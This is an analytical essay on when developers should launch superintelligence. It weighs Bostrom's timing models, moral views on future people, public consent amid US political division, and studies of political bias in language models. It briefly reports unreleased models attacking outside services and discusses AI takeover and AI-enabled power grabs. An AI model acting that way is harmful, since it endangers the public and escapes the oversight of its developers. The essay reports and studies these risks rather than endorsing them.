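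Nobody can measure a fall of 0.6 points in the risk of something that has never happened, so a developer has to judge whether a year of safety work would achieve much. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, shows how heavily the answer depends on how productive safety research is. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than 12 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed, so the company has 30 months in all. In Gan's scenario, safety research has to halve the danger nearly six times, which would take at least 17.2 months even if the company put all its computing power into it. If the research were half as productive as Gan assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and no plan could keep both promises.

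Gan also finds that stopping first to learn sacrifices less than one might expect, because computing power keeps growing. If it quadruples in a year, a company that starts development a year late can follow the original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These numbers come from a scenario built on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't a good reason to believe the real risk is 75%. But they make it hard to claim that a delay must be useless or ruinous.

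### Adding the risk of a bad political settlement

A system could obey its makers perfectly and still leave a small group in control of everyone else. Let b be the chance of a bad political settlement if there is no catastrophe, and for simplicity count such a settlement as a total loss. A launch is then worth (1 − p) × (1 − b) × L1, and waiting a year pays when, roughly,

(fall in p)/(1 − p) + (fall in b)/(1 − b) > d.

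Suppose p is 20% and b is 10%. If waiting a year doesn't affect the political risk, safety work during that year must cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.6 points to justify the delay. The required cut falls to about 0.16 points if waiting lowers the political risk by half a point, and rises to slightly more than one point if waiting raises it by the same amount. A political change far too small for anyone to detect can therefore determine whether a delay is worthwhile.

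Waiting could lower the political risk if legislatures used the time to decide who controls these systems, or if rival governments reached an agreement. It is harder to know whether social division would ease with time. Bostrom describes several ways waiting could make things worse. A pause that exempts national security would move AI work from companies to the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and a greater risk that someone uses AI to stage a coup. Enforcing a long pause would also require a powerful system of control, which could move a society toward totalitarianism.

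Counting every bad settlement as a total loss is crude. A regime that collapsed after fifty years would take up little of a 1,400-year life, so the loss depends largely on whether the regime would last. Servitude that nobody could escape might be worse than death, which would make the loss more than total. Multiplying b by the share of value that people would lose allows for both cases.

### Fast at first, slow at the end

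Bostrom advises developers to move quickly until they can build superintelligence, then pause briefly before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to go much faster once the system exists, because researchers can then test it and use it to help them. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, fast for about another year, and slower after that, so the best pause often lasts months or a few years. In some cases he finds it worth hurrying through the earlier stage to start this faster safety work sooner.

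This model assumes, however, that nothing catastrophic can happen before the launch. Gan separates the danger of operating an AI model, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. If much of the danger comes during development, a pause at the end is too late to prevent it. OpenAI's unreleased models attacked outside services in July 2026, long before anyone would have said it was time to launch. Recursive self-improvement would also make it harder to know when the time to pause was near.

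Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in issue 445 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that critics might compare Bostrom's plan to catching a falling knife, which hurts you if you grab it too early and does its damage below if you grab it too late. A developer may also find it much easier to hurry now and promise to pause later than to keep that promise when its rivals may be close behind. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using some of its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. But he notes that such leads are now only a few months long.

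Bostrom also warns that a badly handled pause could do more harm than good. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later when it would help. If researchers keep improving chips and methods during a pause, lifting it could bring a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability. A short pause could also become permanent. He compares this to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each generation of them may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

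These warnings apply mainly to government bans and international agreements, and much less to a company that holds back its own system for six months while it runs tests.

A longer delay would also do less harm if ordinary medicine improved. Bostrom considers a case in which ageing is about to slow by 90% within five years. A 50-year wait would then harm people less than a ten-year wait would now. But he does not estimate how likely death rates are to fall without superintelligence. This is a serious gap, because existing AI could help medical research during a delay, and the harm from waiting depends on how much it helps.

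### Killing most people to save the rest

In a footnote, Bostrom says p could also be the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. One reader responded online with the example of a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a life of 1,400 years. That averages 42 years per person, which is more than 40, so the launch passes the test. Almost everyone would call this launch monstrous, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations would consider a 97% chance of killing everyone even worse, because the first launch leaves survivors who could rebuild.

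Bostrom replied that he never meant to call a 97% risk acceptable. The rule only identifies when a launch would raise life expectancy, and his later models add some of the considerations it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random share of the population may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the results were equally good by every measure. A massacre that gave everyone the same chance of survival beforehand would also still leave people with very unequal lives.

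The later models also accept high risks. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by a twentieth each year, Bostrom's basic timing model has developers launch when it is still 32%. Killing 32% of people to give the rest long lives is hardly easier to defend. Bostrom's distinction between killing and letting technology progress has some force for a government deciding whether to intervene, but much less for a developer, because a company that launches the system can't say it merely let technology progress.

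Häggström objects that the calculation leaves out what people want. He thinks the average person wouldn't accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Overriding people's preferences on the grounds that they are confused about their own interests would be paternalism with everyone's life at stake. The comparison with surgery also fails here, because a patient decides about her own operation, while a developer would be deciding for eight billion people, most of whom nobody has asked.

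In the discussion that followed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom answered a similar complaint by saying that his analysis doesn't settle who should decide about AI, just as a doctor can work out the odds of an operation and still leave the decision to the patient. That seems right, but a developer that cites the odds still hasn't obtained consent, and the odds can't replace it.

Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, since he can publish a case for haste and, when challenged, say that he was only exploring what one moral view implies. Bostrom did say something like this in the discussion. He doesn't hold the person-affecting view as his whole position, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible one. Philosophers often work this way, and it isn't dishonest. Still, Bostrom writes in the abstract that high risks are "often worth accepting", and a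 chief executive looking for permission to go ahead could easily read no further.

### People who don't exist yet

Leaving out future generations affects the answer more than any of the other assumptions. Bostrom acknowledges this omission and leaves the alternative to later work. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on what we choose. On that view, the loss from extinction would include all the lives that could have followed, while the loss from a year's delay would be far smaller, because most of those people could still be born.

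Counting future people can greatly reduce the fall in risk that the yearly rule requires. Let k be the share of everything at stake that belongs to people alive today. Deaths during the wait affect only that share, so waiting is worthwhile when x > k × d × (1 − p). If present people account for 1% of the total, the required fall in risk drops from 0.6 percentage points to 0.006. Even moderate concern for future people makes a difference: giving them all combined only as much weight as all present people (k = 50%) halves the required fall to 0.3 points.

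This doesn't justify waiting for ever, because war, pandemics or some other technology could destroy civilisation in the meantime. If the chance of that were 0.1% a year and superintelligence would remove it, another year of delay would have to cut the AI risk by about 0.08 percentage points to break even. How strongly an impersonal view favours human survival also varies. AI systems that replaced us might build a civilisation of their own, and someone who thought their lives would be as valuable as ours would consider a takeover a smaller loss than extinction by an asteroid strike.

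Readers of the paper disagreed about how much ordinary people care whether anyone comes after them. One called the person-affecting view sociopathic and pointed out that governments plan for climate change decades ahead and for nuclear waste over centuries. Another cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people, when asked in the most straightforward way, did not find human extinction uniquely bad. Bostrom thinks governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but governments could favor current citizens and still care about future generations.

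Person-affecting views have a well-known problem with choices like this one. Even a few years' delay would change when people meet and have children, and so who is born. If a hasty launch led to a bad political settlement, people born under it might have lives barely worth living. But the launch wouldn't have made them worse off, since without it they would never have existed. As *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views* recounts, philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views. More of them now accept the uncomfortable conclusion that nobody in this position is wronged, and others have built broader versions that avoid it. A developer who wouldn't be willing to defend that conclusion to people born in 2060 should be wary of relying on a narrow version.

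### When it pays to keep the choice open

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. It can favour waiting because a developer that waits can still launch next month, but a launch may be impossible to undo. This advantage depends on the developer learning something while it waits that could change its decision.

Suppose a developer thinks its system is equally likely to carry a 2% or a 38% risk, and a year of testing would show which. If the risk is 38%, three more years of work could lower it to 10%. Launching now gives the average person an 80% chance of living to benefit. If the developer tests first, then launches immediately if the risk is 2% but does the extra work if it is 38%, the chance rises to about 92%, even after allowing for deaths during the wait. If the developer would launch after the test regardless of the result, waiting lowers the chance to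 about 79%.

Most of the gain in this example comes from the repair. Waiting four years without any test would still give about 91%, but people would have waited three years unnecessarily if the system was safe from the start. Bostrom's more detailed model also shows a small benefit from testing. The tests in his model can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one, though they are better at identifying systems that are "clearly terrible". He concludes that a developer should commit to a policy of launching sooner after good results and later after bad ones, rather than fix a date in advance.

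The same reasoning gives weaker support for waiting when the option may disappear, for example because a rival will launch first or a temporary pause will become a permanent ban. It also applies better to safety than to the other grounds for delay, because a company can decide beforehand which test results would end its wait. It would be much harder to specify what result would show that a divided public was ready.

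## Whether a divided society is a reason to wait

People who see social division as a reason to delay powerful AI may have any of three worries. Some think the people who will live with a technology should have a say in it, and that a divided public hasn't given its consent. Others worry that a divided government tends to regulate late or badly. Still others fear that whichever faction holds office when the system arrives will use it against the other side. Each worry calls for a different response, none of which depends on the country becoming united.

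### Consent from people who disagree

The best-known account of how people who disagree can govern one another fairly is *Political Liberalism* (1993), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that free people will go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life even if they all reason carefully, because the evidence is complicated and their experiences differ. Governments still have to make and enforce laws, and he held that they do so legitimately when they follow a constitution whose essentials all citizens could reasonably be expected to endorse. He also held that when the basic terms of society are at stake, officials and voters should justify their choices with reasons that people of other outlooks could accept, which philosophers call public justification.

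Rawls wanted citizens to argue from shared reasons, even if they reached different conclusions. "Humans must be able to shut the system down" is a reason that a Baptist and an atheist can both weigh, while "our side must have it first" isn't. If the debate rests on shared reasons, a law that passes by 52 votes to 48 can be legitimate, and the 48 have a duty to obey it. So a split public can still make a legitimate decision about AI. The legitimacy argument is strongest where nobody with the authority to decide has done so, and no federal law yet sets the terms on which an American company may build systems far more capable than today's.

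A developer could reply that Rawls was writing about governments, and that a company needs no more permission to build an AI system than to build a car. This is a fair reply for products that people can decline to buy, but it works less well for a system that could change work, policing and the balance of power for people who never bought it. It is also hard for a developer to claim to be selling an ordinary product if they expect effects as large as Amodei does in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he compares AI's effect on policy to that of nuclear weapons on geopolitics and the industrial revolution on economies.

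Rawls's principle also leaves open what should happen in the meantime. If every reasonable person had to accept the decision, one reasonable dissenter could block either building powerful AI or banning it. The best reason for making delay the default is that people who lose a vote usually put up with it because they may win the next one, but they might never get a chance to reverse a decision to build superintelligence.

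In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei lists more time for public deliberation as a benefit of pacing. But he says society must have a say in "how this technology is used", which is narrower than the legitimacy argument requires because it could leave developers to decide whether and when to build it.

### A government that acts late

In his policy essay, Amodei describes American lawmaking as very slow and worries that even the government's recent moves on AI are at least a year behind the technology. Legislatures have good reasons to use grave powers carefully, so much of this slowness would exist without division, but division makes it worse. Each party can block the other's bills and undo its rules after the next election, and may spend its own time in office on partisan rules about what models can say.

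In a January 2026 poll of 1,005 registered voters, reported in Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026), 63% lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, almost the same share as in 2023. Voters also disagree about who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 poll of 1,001 voters, reported in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 28% favoured the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

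Despite division in Washington, California, New York and Illinois have passed AI transparency laws, which Anthropic supported. Division is also only part of the reason for the delay in federal regulation, since a more united Congress would have known just as little in 2023 about what form AI's dangers would take.

### Whoever holds office

Amodei's policy essay also describes how a government could use AI to entrench itself. Trained soldiers may refuse an illegal order, but a fully automated drone army might obey it. An AI system could infer every citizen's private opinions from widely available information. He thinks this could happen very quickly or in secret, before courts and legislatures have time to respond.

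Any government might be tempted to abuse a powerful AI system, but one that regards its opponents as a mortal threat has a stronger motive and supporters who will excuse it. Fear of such abuse can also speed up development, because if each party expects the other to abuse the system, each has a reason to want it finished while its own people are in charge.

The latest evidence on American institutions makes this worry more serious. In *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey, Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) conclude that the United States stopped being a liberal democracy in 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, though they still class it as an electoral democracy. Their measure of how far the legislature constrains the president fell by a third in one year, to its lowest level in more than a century. The country's overall score dropped 24% and its rank fell from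 20th to 51st out of 179, according to *US democracy score drops 24% in a single year* (2026). V-Dem builds its measures largely from the judgments of scholars and country experts, so the 24% looks more precise than it is. The score also doesn't measure how much citizens dislike each other, but institutions matter more for the capture argument.

A developer can't respond to the risk of political capture by waiting for better people to take office. If a company delays until a particular party is out of power, it has in effect sided with the other party. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that Democrats took ten state legislative chambers from Republicans on 3 November 2026. Someone who feared Republican misuse of AI could have urged developers to wait for that result, and someone who feared Democrats could have urged them to hurry. The risk of capture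 is a much better reason for limits that would bind either party than for any particular launch date.

### Objections to waiting for agreement

No free society has ever been united, and Rawls thought none could be. He argued that only an oppressive state could keep a whole society to a single moral outlook. A developer that waits for unity may therefore be waiting for something that only such a state could maintain.

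Disagreement can also protect people from a hasty consensus. Six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. The government later used one section of it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans in bulk, until Congress ended the practice in 2015. A country united by fear after a serious AI accident could give its government similar powers just as fast, and a strong opposition might at least make legislators examine the bill before voting on it.

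When one company holds back because the public hasn't consented, the decision passes to the companies that carry on, which haven't asked the public either. The legitimacy argument therefore supports a law or a joint stop much better than a delay by one company. A company acting alone can still ask for such a law and say publicly which decisions it doesn't think it should be making.

The people who would gain most from AI have a claim too. Someone with an untreatable disease may die during a delay that healthier people chose. This is a good reason not to give objectors a veto. But the patient's claim is to a treatment, and existing models may help find one without a new training run.

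### How opinion on AI divides

On the whole, Americans aren't split over the pace of AI, though the argument so far assumes they are. In an AP-NORC poll reported in October in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right, and only 8% said it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats chose "too fast", as did about half of Republicans. Republicans are therefore divided among themselves, but few Americans want AI to develop faster.

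The detailed results depend a good deal on how the question is asked. In the December Fox poll, voters had to choose between a careful approach that manages risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. In September, YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and asked about the two aims separately. Most wanted to slow AI down without stopping it, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can do both only if China also slows down or starts far enough behind. CBS found that opinions didn't closely follow age or party.

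Even the age pattern can change with the wording of the question. In Fox's January poll, voters over 65 were more likely than those under 30 to say that the use of AI was moving too quickly. When AP-NORC asked about the development of AI, young people were more worried than people over 60.

Party matters more when people judge particular dangers. The figures below come from an October Ipsos poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

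| Opinion | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 57% | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk that people can't make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| High risk that AI increases economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| High risk that AI causes human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Most people in both parties fear becoming dependent on AI. They differ by 30 points on inequality, which the parties were arguing about long before AI chatbots. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is close to the kind of shared reason Rawls was looking for. A developer that wants broad support for a delay would do better to appeal to human control than to inequality or competition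 with China, on which the parties' priorities differ.

### The votes on data centres

Voters had a chance to act on some of these opinions on 3 November, when people in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. They favoured limits in 40. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain large projects. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counts 46 of 47 results against data centres in 2026 up to mid-November, with four more votes due in December.

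Voters generally opposed data centres, whether that meant voting yes or no. According to *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), a yes vote meant a limit on data centres in 28 of the November measures and support for them in the other 13. Voters passed 27 of the 28 and defeated all 13. The margins were often large. Two Ohio cities, Urbana and Hubbard, approved outright bans with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Money doesn't seem to have helped the industry much. Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a group that tracks the campaigns, that technology companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1.

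Opposition to new data centres also crosses party lines. Mother Jones reports that most Republicans oppose them in their own communities, although President Trump supports building them. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an Ohio Northern University poll in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed local construction, with little difference between cities, suburbs and farming areas.

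The results do not amount to a national vote on frontier AI. No state held a statewide vote. Residents' petitions, rather than councils, put most of the measures on the ballot, so the votes took place where people were already angry. Their complaints were often about electricity bills, water and pollution. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, told Mother Jones that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Amodei sees the hostility as largely an outlet for wider economic fears about AI. He may be partly right, but that explanation is convenient for an AI company, and people may simply be objecting to the data centres' effect on their bills.

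An NBC exit poll, also reported by Engadget, found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. People aren't very reliable judges of why they voted as they did, and the poll asked about AI and data centres together. Still, after these elections it is hard to argue that the public has no view on AI, or that only activists care about it.

The votes bear directly on legitimacy. Mother Jones traces the movement partly to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged the pollution from an xAI facility and the lack of public oversight. They wanted a real say in whether companies build such facilities near them. Voters in dozens of towns have now claimed that say over the buildings, but nobody has offered them a comparable vote on the AI systems that companies train inside.

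Local limits can also favour whoever built first. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that state law often protects existing approvals, and that operating data centres may command higher rents as new ones become harder to build. A halt to new AI training could have a similar effect, because a company with a strong finished model would keep selling it while later entrants had nothing to sell.

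### Whether time would help

The case for waiting assumes that the country would be in better shape afterwards, and recent history isn't encouraging. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported on a YouGov survey of 1,001 people, conducted in July 2023 for a think tank that favours caution. It found that 72% wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. Three in four Democrats and the same share of Republicans thought AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. More than three years later, most people still want to slow down, and no national decision has followed. This isn't a fair test of a delay, because companies didn't slow down, but it does show that a large and stable majority can exist for a long time without producing a law.

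The partisan gap in concern about AI has reversed since 2023. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the share of each party's supporters who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In 2023, the figures were 59% of Republicans and 46% of Democrats. By June 2026, they were 49% and 56%, a swing of 20 points between the parties. Most of the swing came from liberal Democrats, among whom concern rose from 45% to 63%, and conservative Republicans, among whom it fell by 14 points. Views in the middle hardly changed.

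The gap between the parties' views on AI is smaller than it was in 2023, so AI isn't yet a settled partisan issue. But opinion has moved far in a short time and could move again, and people may be taking their cue from whoever is in the White House. If they are, two more years of campaigning could turn a worry that most people share into a test of party loyalty. A developer that wants the public to decide while people in both parties still share views on AI has a reason to ask for that decision soon, even if it then waits a long time before building.

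V-Dem's figures create a similar problem for the capture argument. A system that arrives in 2029 will face fewer checks than one that arrives in 2027 if legislative constraints keep weakening, but more if the midterm results lead to a more assertive Congress. Nord and colleagues find that elections themselves remained sound in 2025, so a recovery is possible but not assured. Under the break-even rule for delay, a change of half a percentage point in the political risk can decide whether a year's wait is worthwhile, and nobody can forecast American politics that precisely.

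### AI as mediator and persuader

AI also affects how divided people are, so what companies release during a delay matters. The most hopeful experiment tested the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought fair discussion could make political decisions legitimate. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind had small groups in Britain write down their opinions on a political question. A language model drafted statements that the group might agree on, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The members criticised the winning statement, and the system revised it.

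Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. The advantage is modest, but a machine that does about as well as a person could serve thousands of groups at once. The participants were volunteers in a calm setting, with no party leaders telling them what to think. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. Even so, a developer that says it wants time for public deliberation could pay for a similar process, run by people it doesn't employ, rather than hope deliberation happens on its own.

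People can also use AI to win a dispute instead of mediating it. In a number of experiments, AI systems have changed people's minds at least as well as human persuaders did. Either side can use such a system, and if both do, people end up further apart and more certain of their views. A developer could also use its own system to argue for the launch date it prefers.

The legitimacy argument for delay is weaker if companies stop training new models but keep selling persuasive ones to political campaigns, because the public will then spend the extra time deliberating about AI while campaigns use AI to influence it. Consent obtained this way would give a company very little legitimacy. Anyone who delays for the sake of public debate should therefore also limit the political use of existing models.

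### A date or a condition

A developer can wait until a set date or until a condition is met. The November ballot measures include both kinds of delay. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums, which end regardless of what anyone has learned by then. Bonatesta reports that Grove City, Ohio, instead required voters to approve large developments, which it defined by limits on land, water and power (20 megawatts). Perry, Ohio, made certain tax incentives conditional on financial guarantees to the community.

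With a fixed date, everyone knows when the delay ends, and nobody has to judge whether society is ready. But a government that doesn't want to act can wait for the date to pass. A condition gives people something to do during the delay, provided that outsiders can check whether it has been met. They couldn't check "when society is less divided," because nobody could say when that had happened. "When 60% of the public approves" is hardly better, since a pollster could probably reach 60% by changing the question.

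Better conditions would concern institutions, for example:

- **Legitimacy:** Congress has held a recorded vote on a law that says who may authorise training above a stated level of capability. The vote can be close. Failing that, a citizens' assembly chosen by lot has published its recommendations, and the company has answered each of them in writing.
- **Competence:** Qualified outside testers have examined the model for the four dangers in Amodei's legislative proposal, which are cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research that could accelerate the other three. A public body also has the legal power to block the model. Amodei would confine that power to these four dangers and add protection against political favouritism.
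- **Capture:** Every military or police contract requires the system to comply with court orders, and inspectors appointed by both parties can read a complete record of how the government uses it.

A company that judges for itself whether it has met a condition will be tempted to decide that it has. If the condition is a new law, a few senators may be able to keep the company waiting indefinitely, whether they oppose AI or own shares in a competitor. Opponents can also keep adding requirements. So a condition needs an outside judge, wording fixed in advance and a date for review. If Congress still hasn't voted by then, the judge could extend the delay once, publish the reasons and name the people who blocked the vote.

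The capture condition is the easiest for a company to start on alone. The company can't make Congress vote, but it can refuse to sign a contract that lacks these terms, and it can offer the same terms to the next administration.

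## How present conflicts enter AI systems

While a company waits for Congress to vote, it keeps training models on what people write now, under current government rules. Present conflicts reach those models through the text they learn from, their developers' choices, state rules about what they may say, and the work they do for one country against another. Many of these conflicts are contingent, meaning that they arise from present circumstances and could have been otherwise or could end. This may give a developer another reason to wait, because a system built during a conflict may favor one side.

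### The text models learn from

During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in text people have written. It learns the writers' hostilities along with their knowledge, because both help it predict the text. If most published text in a language praises a government, praise becomes the most likely answer to a question about that government in that language.

The most basic kind of partisanship is favouring one's own group. Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, had 56 models complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are", and a separate program rated each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. The odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative sentence were 115% higher after "They are" than after "We are". In the human writing that developers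 commonly use for training, both figures were just under 70%. Most of the models were statistically indistinguishable from the human average.

Hu and colleagues then trained some older models further on tweets by American Republicans and Democrats. The extra odds of a negative "They are" sentence rose from 82% to 550%. When they removed every sentence that praised the writer's own side or attacked the other before training, a small model ended up about as biased as it had been originally, or less. This is good evidence that hostile text causes hostile output, at least in small models.

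A follow-up study, *Localized, unstable, and entangled* (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, October 2026), tested four open models with 660 prompts about political, religious and other identities and traced the same bias to a small set of internal connections. Disrupting those connections reduced the bias but also made the models worse at grammar and common sense. The largest of the four, Llama-3 8B, is far from the frontier, and most of the instruction-following models in the earlier study were already less biased than the raw ones, so someone chatting with a current assistant is unlikely to see anything as crude as "They are evil".

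Governments can fill the web with their views much more systematically than partisans can. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large open training dataset for text scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of its Chinese-language documents, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned certain political leaders and institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked official sites would miss most of them.

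To test whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues further trained Llama 2, an open model with little Chinese in its original training data, on different kinds of Chinese text. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, it answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the government than the original model did almost 80% of the time. Ordinary Chinese web text and unscripted state news on the same topics also moved it in that direction, but less, so the scripted articles had an effect beyond that of adding more Chinese text.

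The evidence on commercial models is more indirect, because outsiders can't see their training data. In a blind comparison by Waight and colleagues, nine annotators found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China than the English one in 75% of cases. The tests dated from 2023 and 2024, so Messing, a co-author, repeated several of them on current models, all of which still gave more pro-government answers in Chinese. Across 38 countries, each home to most speakers of its language, the models' answers in that language favoured the government more where the press was less free (a correlation of −0.89 with press freedom). The newer models had also memorised more of the state's phrases. Waight and colleagues concede that each of their studies has other possible explanations. Even so, the extra training on Llama 2 shows that the mechanism works, and the same pattern appears in commercial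 models.

State media may dominate smaller languages more easily, because there is less other writing in them. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8% of all web data in Uyghur. Many Uyghurs live under the Chinese government's control in Xinjiang, so a model could learn a good part of their language from a government they are in conflict with.

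In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate twenty statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Half the statements took Russia's side and half Ukraine's. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but on a scale that runs to 100, they did so by 70 points in Ukrainian, 54 in Swedish, 45 in Russian and 43 in Mandarin. Countries whose languages drew more pro-Ukrainian answers also tended to give Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies (the correlation was −0.71, negative because he scored leaning towards Ukraine as negative).

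Chupilkin suspects that wartime propaganda has spread into the training data, though he hasn't traced it there. Part of the pattern may instead come from models' poor grasp of some languages. The weakest lean toward Ukraine, 27 points, was in Sango, spoken in the Central African Republic. Training data probably contains very little Sango, and a model that interprets a statement poorly may give it a middling score, which would look the same as weaker support for Ukraine. Poor grasp of the language doesn't explain the results in Russian or Mandarin.

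Models' left–right leanings seem to vary less between languages, at least among a few Western ones. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how five models answered a standard political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. All five scored left of centre on economics in every language, although their exact positions varied from one language to another.

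### What developers choose

After pre-training comes post-training, in which a developer trains the model to give the kind of answers the developer wants. People, or another model guided by written principles, compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This stage settles many contested questions, because someone has to decide whether a blunt answer about Taiwan or abortion is better than a cautious one.

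*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* did most to start the argument about developers' influence. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, without mentioning that they were interested in opinions. In a fresh conversation, each model then judged how favourable its own description was. A single scale running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism accounted for 55% of the variation in the results.

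How favourably the models treated political figures varied with both the language and the developer's home region. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with progressive values, and xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to establish causes, and because the models graded their own answers, some of the differences may come from the grading.

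Bladon and Bent (2026) came closer to identifying a cause in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, which compared seven open models before and after post-training. They described clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and asked which had acted more justifiably. They also swapped the countries' roles and asked the opposite question, so that a model that tended to pick the first answer wouldn't look biased. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to even-handed about China before post-training, but favoured it at odds of about 18 to 1 afterwards. All three Western models moved against China, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

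Bladon and Bent's title claims more than seven small models can support. A split at least as lopsided as six out of seven would turn up by chance about one time in eight, though a test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives stronger support. Only Qwen ended up clearly on China's side. They also concede that the untreated models may have had preferences that a multiple-choice question didn't bring out. The Llama 2 experiment showed that text alone can shift a model's answers, and the shift survived ordinary English-language post-training. Probably the text supplies the associations and post-training strongly affects which of them users see.

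AI models do not necessarily side with the country where they were developed. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025), researchers gave two surveys of moral and social values to ten Chinese and ten American models, and all twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. *Estimating the Geopolitical Preferences of Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four models would vote on UN resolutions and found that DeepSeek, from China, was more pro-American than GPT-5, Gemini or Claude Sonnet. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025), models agreed less with a statement when told that it came from "a person from China", and DeepSeek's agreement dropped the most.

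Asking a model to justify its answers can change its geopolitical bias. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) had models score identical policies described as backed by the United States, the European Union, China or Russia. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet and Gemini gave lower scores to policies said to be backed by China or Russia. DeepSeek mostly did not, but it scored those policies much lower when asked for a short justification.

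These studies measure the opinions that models express, but whom the models help may matter more. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on requests for help in gaining power or taking it from someone else. Each request was put in both directions, for example with an American user and a Chinese target and then the reverse. Overall, models from both countries were more willing to help others take power from Americans than to help Americans take it from others. The researchers found no such bias in similar requests that didn't involve power.

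The effect was small, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 percentage points between the American and Chinese sides. Martorell and colleagues argue that small differences could add up over the enormous number of conversations people have with these systems. That is possible, but they switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, and a model that reasons first might behave differently. The study tests the "creators' ideology" thesis better than most because it has many models, a control and a comparison in both directions, and its results count against the thesis. Developers clearly shape their models, but they don't reliably make them favor the developers' own country.

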